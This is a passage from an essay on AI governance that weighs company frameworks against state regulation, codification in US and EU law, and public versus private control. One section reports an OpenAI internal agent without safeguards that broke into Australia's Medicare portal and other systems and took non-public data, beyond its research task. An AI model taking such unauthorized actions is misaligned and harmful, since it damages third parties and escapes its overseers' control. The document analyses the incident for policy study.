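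Outsiders know most after release, when customers, researchers and officials can try the model. The US government restricted Fable 5 because of a way around its safeguards, which is the kind of flaw people outside a company can find. The company still knows more about how the model behaves without safeguards and which known problems it chose to accept. A government that licensed only public releases would step in when it depends least on the company's information, and would have no say at the stages where it relies on the company most.

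This gap in knowledge affects both whether the state takes over a decision and how much the company's process still shapes it afterward. If officials rely on tests the company designed and records it chose to keep, that process will continue to influence the decision even when the state is formally in charge.

### Eighty-three days

The best-documented example began on 18 June 2026 in the United States (early on 19 June in eastern Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public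 health insurance scheme.

The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, created a small test file, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) reports that the agent also got into three other systems.

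| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
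| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public | 97 |

For most of this time, neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have known about the breach. OpenAI learnt of it in August while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. That review covered billions of runs. If the company had decided against the review, Australia might never have found out. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also ask why the government's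 systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that this was a mistake. Meanwhile, Services Australia did not know that its portal had a flaw, which another attacker could have found and used.

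The case is good evidence that a company's internal choices can determine whether a government learns of an incident, though it gives little reason to think those choices are wise. OpenAI had let an agent without the usual safeguards reach the live internet, had no alarm that caught the break-in at the time, and sent its warning to an inbox that nobody opened for almost 36 hours.

People outside the companies also don't know how typical the case is, because the public hears only about breaches that companies disclose or victims detect. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar break-ins at Australian government websites and found none. That is reassuring if the search was done well, but Australians have to take the company's word that it was.

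### Would reporting duties and inspectors close the gap?

A defender of the displacement argument can reply that the law allowed OpenAI to wait. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required the company to disclose such incidents. According to Qubit, the company had probably committed no crime in Australia, and the federal police opened no case because nobody had made a formal complaint. Governments can change this by making companies report incidents and by placing inspectors inside the companies.

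The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most serious within two. Suppose Australia had had the same deadlines, that the breach had counted as serious, and that the clock had started on 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly recorded it. The 15-day limit would have moved the report from day 83 to day 69, and the two-day limit would have moved it to day 56. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

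Better monitoring could save much more time. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. As a result, he said, OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is only one case, and the account comes from the company itself, but it suggests that detection made more difference than any reporting deadline could have.

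A law can require monitoring too. In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to maintain security controls at every stage of development, accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the government had published no draft bill and had not said which companies or models the rules would cover.

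Under such a law, the company would still make many of the judgments behind a report. Albanese said companies would have to report "misaligned behaviour", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. Models do many unexpected things in training, most of them harmless, so somebody has to decide which ones should set off an alarm and which ones the government needs to hear about. Unless the regulator can make those decisions itself, company staff will make them, following company procedures.

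The government also has to be able to use what it receives. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and Services Australia has a poor record of meeting deadlines. An audit found that the agency reported 117 of 165 notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them. An internal review in 2023 had already found that it was failing to finish its assessments within the legal limit of 30 days, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Those cases mostly involved customers who had given their details to impostors, so they are not close parallels, but they show that a legal deadline does not guarantee a prompt report, even from a government agency.

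Resident inspectors could find things out without waiting for a report. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. An inspector who saw OpenAI's record of the breach on 12 August could have told the government that day, if the law allowed it. This would have saved about as much time as a very strict reporting duty.

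Finding the breach in June would have been much harder. OpenAI's security team had not noticed it among billions of runs, and a handful of inspectors reading the same logs would probably have missed it too. They would have needed their own automated monitoring or the power to order a search. Access matters too, and critics of OpenAI's current programme say its outside assessors can't see the staff's internal messages, where early worries about an incident might first appear.

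Australia also has limited power over a company that trains its models abroad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon instead. The proposed rules would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, which could lose access to that market if they didn't comply. A developer with no Australian business could ignore that threat, but its agents could still break into an Australian website. The committee suggested that companies training models offshore could meet the requirements through a network of national AI safety institutes, which would need other governments to cooperate.

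The US government does not have this problem with the leading American companies, because its officials and courts can reach them. Leung's argument about borders is therefore a reason to doubt that most states could displace company decisions, but it is weak when applied to the US. The US government's main difficulty would be knowing what to ask of the companies.

Penalties could make companies less willing to look for problems. The review that followed the breach asked the government to consider a new offence for companies whose models cause harm that the companies failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent. Walsh wanted executives to face criminal liability because he thinks fines don't deter such rich companies. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and a company that expects prosecution for whatever it finds may prefer not to search. The committee's answer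 was to stop regulators from penalizing companies on the basis of information they must report, while leaving regulators free to investigate independently. This protects a company that searches and reports, but to deter one that never searches, a regulator would need another way to discover what the company had missed.

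## The case that company rules matter because they become law

Legislators who require AI companies to test their models have to give some details of the tests, and they have mostly taken those details from policies the companies had already published. Writing a company practice into law or official standards is called codification. People who expect a lot of codification agree with the displacement argument that governments will intervene, but they think intervention makes lab governance more valuable, because governments build on what companies already do.

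In the earlier calculation for the displacement argument, a quarter of the company's effect survived a takeover. If a law instead extends one company's testing rule to its rivals and doubles the good it does, carry-over is 2. With the same 80% chance of intervention, the expected effect is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 times what it would be if governments did nothing. This credits the company with the whole law, which is too generous if legislators would have written a similar rule without its example.

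### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, set out the strategy in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper, but he had helped develop the idea with METR in 2023.

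In his main example, a model crosses the "tripwire" if its advice would give someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do this shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

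People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on this rule, because those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than some tests.

The hard part is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced one, which nobody can do. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen, but that is slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 set the model easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. A model that does badly on these probably can't coach a weapon-maker, but doing well doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky expected companies to find out by trial which tests were practical. He expected industry standards and outside audits to follow, and then regulations based on what had worked.

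He did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, because companies would still race for large commercial opportunities and new developers would join the race. In the end, he wrote, "AI developers should be regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves." On this view, a company framework is a prototype for law, and even a mediocre one can be useful if legislators learn from it.

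### Why governments borrow from companies

Most simply, a published framework gives legislators a text to start from. California's SB 53, the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, includes a finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". The finding, which appears in AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), adds that not all developers report enough and that reporting must therefore be mandatory. New York's legislature repeated the passage almost word for word in the State Senate's *S. 8828*.

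Existing company practice also answers the objection that a safety measure can't be done. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because he thought it wasn't based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York complained that her state's first bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both governors later signed laws built around documents the largest companies were already producing. But a company that runs a test every few months has shown only that the test can be done, not that it catches the danger.

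The law can also penalize a company for breaking its own policy. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The state's attorney general can therefore go to court to enforce a policy that a company put on its website to reassure people.

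Making companies' promises legally binding will presumably encourage them to write vaguer ones. A company that promises to test its best model every three months breaks the law if it misses a test, but one that promises to test "as appropriate" is very hard to catch. And although the law makes it riskier to break a promise quietly, a company can still withdraw one whenever it likes, without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

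The last way company rules can shape law is through people who have worked in or with AI companies. Jade Leung, who argued in 2018 that companies should lead, later worked on governance at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. New laws increase the demand for such people. Illinois now requires outside audits of the largest developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study whether independent verification organizations could work, according to DLA Piper (2026). Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are obvious candidates for this work because companies have let them practise on real models. The state may also adopt the companies' ideas about which tests are good enough.

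### From company policy to statute

Tracing one requirement, that a developer test for dangerous capabilities and have a response ready, is the easiest way to see how much of a company's commitment remains once it becomes law.

The first company policies differed on how to respond to dangerous models. OpenAI scored each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. It would deploy a model only if the score was medium or below once protections were in place, and develop it further only if the score was high or below. Anthropic tied each level of danger to a set of protections and promised to pause if it couldn't meet them. Google DeepMind named critical capability levels but would choose the protections case by case.

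Legislators who copied company frameworks were partly copying ideas that officials and nonprofits had helped to shape. Britain promoted similar frameworks around its 2023 summit. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They said that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

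California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests models against them, applies protections, and reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

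California copied the structure of the company frameworks but left out the stopping rule. A company that described its thresholds could comply even if it set them so high that no model ever reached them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, acknowledges that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The reporting duty is narrow and would probably not have covered OpenAI's Medicare breach, which injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. The law gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so Washington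 can override a codified rule much as it can a voluntary one.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so a code of practice fills it in. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter looks a lot like a company framework. Companies that sign it set tiers of risk, at least some of them defined by what a model can do, and decide in advance which risks are acceptable.

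The code keeps the stopping rule that California left out. Signatories agree not to develop, sell or use a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. Every signatory must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The code usually requires outside evaluators, as well as a report to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show that it meets the Act's duties some other way. The Commission can fine a company that breaches those duties and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

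New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. An early version published by the State Senate required developers to test whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and to write safety protocols specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The final version, signed in March 2026, adopts California's list of ten topics that a framework must cover, with a small change that may matter in court. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

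New York added a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, which large developers will pay for and which can write further rules. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which mainly covers the developer's identity, owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the office does not judge whether the model is safe.

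Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows the California and New York laws and generally takes the stricter version where they differ, according to DLA Piper. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in the country. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a compliance audit. Such an audit would check whether a company had done what it said it would do, so a company that had promised very little could still pass.

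| Rules | Who sets the danger thresholds | What must happen when a model crosses one | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company frameworks, 2023–24 | The company | Set protections or a pause (OpenAI, Anthropic); protections chosen case by case (Google DeepMind) | None |
| California, SB 53 | The company | Whatever its framework says | $1 million per violation |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | The company, for dangers that include four the code names | No going ahead unless the company judges the risk acceptable | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
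| New York, RAISE Act | The company | Whatever its framework says | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company | Whatever its framework says, with a yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all of these systems, governments require companies to have a policy, and the American states also require them to follow it, but each company still sets its own thresholds. If a company's staff set the threshold for bioweapons badly, no American regulator is required to correct it. Someone at a company who improves that threshold therefore still affects what happens, and in the American states the law then requires the company to follow the improved version.

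For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation would be about $1 million in California and $600 million in Europe. A company could commit several violations at once, and a lawsuit would embarrass it, but the American fines alone are unlikely to change its decision about whether to release a valuable model.

### The case that commitments crowd out law

Voluntary commitments could instead make binding rules weaker or less likely, an effect called crowding out. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett gave a formal account of it in a 2000 paper on pollution, *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*.

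In their model, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to organize and demand a law. Organizing takes effort and money, since people have to inform themselves, find one another and pay for a campaign. If the public does organize, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard. Firms can foresee this, so they may clean up just enough that a campaign isn't worth the trouble.

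Suppose a campaign would win a law worth 100 to the public and would cost 30, leaving a gain of 70. Firms can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing something worth slightly more than 70. If the campaign would cost 80, something worth slightly more than 20 is enough. If it would cost more than 100, nobody will campaign and firms needn't do anything. Voluntary restraint is therefore strongest where the threat of a law is most credible. The three economists found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals, which showed that firms cut their releases faster in places where more people belonged to conservation groups.

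Crowding out isn't always bad in this model. In the first example, the public gets slightly more than 70 without having to lobby for it, and firms avoid both lobbying and a stricter standard. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which everyone is better off, counting the costs of influencing policy.

The result depends on the public knowing what it is getting. If people accept a promise that looks worth 70 but delivers 40, they have given up a net gain of 70 for it. This is a bigger problem for AI than for a factory that has to publish its emissions, because few people outside a company can tell a good test for deception from a bad one.

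The promise also has to last. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it, but a company can change a safety policy in an afternoon. Once the campaign ends, the campaigners would have to pay the 30 again to restore the threat. The model also includes only the interests of people who might take part. Californian campaigners will not fully count the harm a dangerous AI model could do in Kenya or to people not yet born, so a promise that satisfies them may still be much too weak.

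### Lobbying and talent

Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, make a broader argument against relying on the companies. They argue that frontier AI needs vast sums from investors and cloud providers who want a return. A company that let safety block too many profitable products would lose their support to a less careful rival. So even a company with sincere founders ends up opposing outside constraints or, when it can't avoid them, steering legislators towards ones it can easily accept.

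Critics argue that codifying company rules is a poor way to write a law, because it starts from measures the regulated companies already like. Those companies might favour rules that suit their own technical strengths or hold back smaller competitors. Supporters reply that companies know the technology and will cooperate more readily with rules they helped to shape. The critics accept that companies have the expertise but don't see why their cooperation is needed, since democracies regulate many industries against their wishes.

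The critics also worry about where talented people work. AI companies hire policy staff from the nonprofits that campaign for safety, and many idealistic graduates regard these company jobs as the best available. But executives can veto a proposal that would hurt the business or cut the budget of the team behind it, so even honest employees learn what not to suggest. Legislators may then treat the policy team's advice as impartial, although they would see the same advice from an oil company as lobbying. The critics would rather these people worked in government or for independent groups, except in technical safety research, where they think a company's interests and the public's overlap much more.

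This conflicts directly with the hope that company staff will later supply the state's expertise. Leung and Christiano show that people do move from companies to government, but two famous examples are weak evidence of which way people usually move. A company job may be good for public policy if someone learns how evaluations work and leaves after three years for a regulator, but probably not if she stays for fifteen years and holds shares in the company.

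The argument about profits overstates how readily companies will drop inconvenient promises. Breaking a public promise hurts a company's standing with employees and customers, and may expose it to lawsuits if it used the promise to attract investors. The companies also did not invent their frameworks alone. Still, after SB 53 had passed, Anthropic gave up its obligation to pause, and the law could make the company explain the change but not reverse it.

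### What would tell codification from crowding out?

The best evidence would come from comparing similar legislatures, some dealing with companies that had made safety commitments and others with companies that hadn't. No such comparison exists, since the same few companies operate everywhere. But the two accounts predict different things about how laws get made.

In their findings, legislators in California and New York treated companies' voluntary frameworks as a reason to make reporting compulsory for everyone. If voluntary commitments crowded out law, legislators should have said that companies already had the problem in hand. The findings are good evidence that commitments did not prevent legislation in those states, but they can't show whether commitments prevented it elsewhere, because a legislature that never takes up a bill leaves no findings.

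Crowding out could also weaken a law without stopping it, and here the record looks worse. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required safety protocols before training, and required outside audits. A first offence could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and repeat offences up to 30%. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, was much narrower from the start, and legislators then cut it further. They dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed assessments of internal use from public view. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the changes were meant "to address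 opposition concerns".

New York followed a similar path. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The final law neither requires third-party audits nor protects whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

Somebody weakened these laws, but the cuts are weak evidence that company commitments were responsible. Most groups on record as opposing SB 53 or demanding changes to it were business associations, which also oppose regulation in industries that have no safety frameworks. Anthropic, whose framework was the oldest, supported the bill, but it required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing and imposed the same duties on its rivals. A company's support would mean more if the bill required something expensive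 that no company was doing yet.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't fit a simple story of company promises crowding out legislation either. He worried that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", and said safety protocols must be adopted. He did not argue that the companies' promises were enough. But official reasons aren't always the real ones, and a governor who knows that companies already publish safety policies may find it easier to veto a bill.

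Later state laws went further than California's SB 53, which favours the codification case and suggests that voluntary frameworks did not set a ceiling on what legislators would demand. New York shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped, starting them two years earlier than California had planned. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom had presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and two have built on it. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in those states anyway.

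So far, commitments have helped produce laws, at least in these states, but mostly laws about procedure. Companies must write a policy, run tests, publish results and report disasters. The part of Karnofsky's idea that would burden them most is the duty to stop when protections aren't ready. The EU's code includes that duty, but none of the three American statutes do. Company lobbying is one plausible reason. Another is that legislators can require a document without understanding the science, but a stopping rule needs a threshold that somebody will defend.

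The Illinois audits should provide better evidence from 2028. Auditors will have to compare what companies promised with what they did, and any company that falls short can either improve its conduct or weaken its promises. If most weaken their promises, writing company frameworks into law will have weakened them.

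## Who ought to be responsible: companies, governments or both

Someone can be certain that governments will take over the important decisions about AI and still think they shouldn't. People who work on lab governance need a view on whether governments should, because their work can make a takeover easier or harder. An employee who thinks elected governments should decide will want her company to keep its test results in a form officials can use, and she may think it harmful to strengthen a board structure that shields the company from outside control. A colleague who distrusts the government will want that structure to be as strong as possible.

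### The case for public control

Forethought objects to private control mainly because of the power it could confer, rather than the risk of accidents. If the first organisation with AGI became in effect a world government, whoever ran it would hold political power over everyone. Corporate boards and shareholder votes were not designed to control that kind of power and have never been tested at it.

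Forethought argues that a company would by default build its AI to obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. An AI that obeyed the chief executive would probably make him an autocrat. Governing bodies offer some protection, but he might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once he had AGI. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Democracies at least have experience of governing, and they have a better claim to political power.

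In this scenario, existing safeguards would be weaker than they look. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal works only because staff, banks and courts then treat someone else as in charge. An executive whose AI could do most of the company's work would depend much less on their cooperation.

Forethought holds these views weakly, and only so far as the world-government scenario is credible. It would prefer a coalition of democracies to take charge, so that if one member turned authoritarian, the others could resist. The coalition's rules would be temporary, and its members would renegotiate them later. If a company builds AGI first, Forethought expects the company's government to take over anyway, but hastily and without other countries. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to plan for public control early, because public control imposed during a crisis would probably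 be done badly.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the United States should take over both companies if investors lose confidence in their business and they collapse. They write that the companies' founders feared what profit-seeking firms would do with AI, but market incentives then turned their own labs into such firms. They also doubt that the business will ever be sustainably profitable, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months, and compete with free ones that are nearly as good.

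Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Local or regional public bodies would own the data centres and run them like water or electricity utilities, under strict rules about fees. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and salaries would fall to civil service levels. The new agencies would aim to make AI useful rather than try to replace people with AGI.

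This proposal deals with bankrupt companies, but a very dangerous company could be very profitable. The pay cut could also undo much of the benefit. Schneier and Sanders accept that some employees would leave, and if other private labs still paid more, those employees could include the people who know how to test the models. The state would then own the organisation without much of its expertise, and carry-over would be low. The remaining staff would still need a procedure for deciding when to stop a training run, since public ownership doesn't provide one.

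### The case for letting companies refuse

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host government, probably the American one, could still ban a product, halt development until a company met safety standards, or insist on vetting its staff. But the government would promise not to seize the company, and the company could refuse to build or sell anything it thought harmful. Bostrom calls this a "dual veto". A project would need the approval of both the company and the government, whereas a state-run programme would need only the government's.

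Suppose the company would wrongly approve a dangerous project one time in four, and the government one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it in 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of cases, compared with 20% if the government decides alone. But requiring both approvals also blocks more good projects. If each wrongly rejects 10% of those, together they block 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

A company and a government may well make the same mistakes. If both fear falling behind China, for example, that fear could lead both to approve the same dangerous project. Bostrom also wants them to work unusually closely, perhaps through regular meetings, officials stationed inside the company or a standing oversight board. That would help the government keep up, but people who work together every day tend to overlook the same problems.

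Competition is a bigger problem for the company's veto. Bostrom notes that when one company turns down a profitable product, another may supply it. If a government needs only one of five companies to agree, and each independently has a 30% chance of agreeing, the government has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding a supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon two military uses, for example, it could withhold only its own models. A company's right to refuse is therefore most valuable when the company has a large lead or its rivals have similar rules. Bostrom takes no position in the paper on whether one AGI company would be better than several.

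Bostrom also disputes that government control is more representative. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalized American project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal say, the coefficient would be about 0.96 for the American project, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide.

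Both figures describe extreme inequality, and the difference between them is too small to matter much. Bostrom acknowledges that a poor farmer in Malawi would still have almost no influence under his plan, but he thinks the realistic alternatives would give her even less. In his illustration, founders could also hold shares that carry 1,000 votes each. His stronger point is that voters may have little control over a secret government project. Even Harry Truman, as vice president of the United States, did not learn about the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt died.

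Bostrom thinks regulation would be too slow in a fast takeoff. He writes that nobody runs a military campaign by issuing regulations, and that AI development would similarly depend on the judgment of whoever was in charge at the time. This makes some lab governance more valuable, especially the rules for choosing and removing those people. He suggests that lab boards should meet more often than the boards of ordinary large companies and have more resources for internal oversight.

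The plan also depends on the government keeping its promise not to seize the company, even though AGI would make seizure very tempting. Bostrom suggests, among other things, giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that American data centres would shut down unless enough of those governments regularly sent a signal. The US government seems very unlikely to agree to this for a technology it considers vital to national security. Without a safeguard of this kind, the company would keep its veto only as long as the government allowed it.

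The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects even to small government stakes in AI companies. It argues that officials responsible for an industry come to protect its existing companies. In the late 1970s, President Carter appointed an economist to the agency that controlled American airlines' routes and fares, who concluded that the airlines had so much influence over the agency that the government should abolish it. More recently, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. R Street fears that officials with similar power over an AI company would use it to influence what the company's models tell people.

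These are good reasons to expect politicians to use a stake for political purposes. They are weaker evidence that the government would be worse than a company at preventing a catastrophe. R Street wants many competing AI companies, partly to protect free speech, but that competition makes it easy to replace a company that refuses dangerous work. R Street does accept generally applicable regulation, so its argument against government ownership is compatible with safety laws that cover every developer.

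Some effective altruists argue that politicians have little reason to protect foreigners or future generations, who can't vote for them, but strong reasons to want better weapons. They cite nuclear technology, where governments regulated civilian power strictly while racing one another to build bombs. If governments treat AI the same way, they could hold back medical research while leaving autonomous weapons unrestricted.

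One objection is that a government can buy military AI whether or not it regulates companies, and leaving them unregulated therefore wouldn't prevent an arms race. Commercial research also contributes to military AI, so rules that slow companies would probably slow the armed forces too. This makes the nuclear comparison a better argument against letting the government direct what companies build than against letting it block a dangerous release.

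### Does it matter that someone else might act?

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for regulation, but neither the president nor Congress was in a hurry to provide it. Blaze Media's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of the companies later that month, "They can slow down any time they want to."

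The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple version of this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to act, and a player who acts loses *c*. Both receive a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*, if at least one acts, and nothing if neither does. Each wants the problem solved but prefers that the other player act.

Let *q* be the probability that the other player holds back. Acting is worth *b* − *c*, whatever the other does. Holding back is worth *b* if the other acts, so on average it is worth *b*(1 − *q*). In the mixed equilibrium, where both players choose at random and neither can do better by changing the odds, the two options must be worth the same:

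*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*), so *q* = *c*/*b*.

The probability that neither player acts is (*c*/*b*)², where *c* is the cost of acting and *b* is the benefit. If *c* is 30% of *b*, each player holds back 30% of the time, so neither acts in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases.

A player who knew that nobody else could help would act every time, because *b* is larger than *c*. Adding a second capable player therefore raises the chance that nobody acts from zero to 9%. Neither player is better off on average, since each still ends up with *b* − *c*. With *n* players, the chance that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1), which is about 24% for six players.

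The game also has two equilibria in which one player always acts and the other never does. This is a good reason to assign responsibility explicitly, as a swimming pool does when it hires a lifeguard. A law that names who must test a model could prevent a failure even if it named the less suitable party.

The model fits best when a company and a government can do the same job. Suppose either could pay for an expensive test of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons, and would share the result. Each might then skip the test, hoping the other would run it.

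But a company and a government rarely face the same costs. Suppose acting would cost a company 60% of its benefit and a government 10% of its benefit. In the mixed equilibrium, each player holds back just often enough to make the other indifferent between acting and waiting, so the government holds back 60% of the time and the company only 10%. Strangely, this predicts that the player with the higher relative cost acts more often. In practice, people would probably expect the government to act, and the company would wait for it. Costs are also hard to estimate. Even asking for a law can hurt a company. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic's draft federal bill put the company on the defensive.

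More importantly, a company and a government often can't replace each other. A company can delay its own model but can't stop its rivals, while a government can stop all of them but relies on companies for much of what it knows. If the danger goes away only when both act, a player gains by acting only if the chance that the other acts is higher than *c*/*b*, or 30% in the first example. In the volunteer's dilemma, where either could solve the problem alone, a player gains by acting only if that chance is *below* 1 − *c*/*b*, or 70%. So a company that is confident the government will step in has a reason to act if the solution needs both, but a reason not to if either could solve the problem alone.

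Diekmann's players also count only their own benefits, but an AI catastrophe would hurt many people who work for neither the company nor the government. If both players gave those people enough weight to make *b* ten times larger, *c*/*b* would fall from 0.3 to 0.03, and the chance that neither acts would be only 0.09%.

The game also assumes that neither player caused the problem, whereas an AI company creates the danger it is deciding whether to prevent. The owner of a chemical plant may sensibly buy fewer fire engines if the town has plenty, but he still has to close an open valve. Similarly, an AI company may leave some work, such as tracking foreign hackers, to a capable government, but that doesn't entitle it to train a model it can't control.

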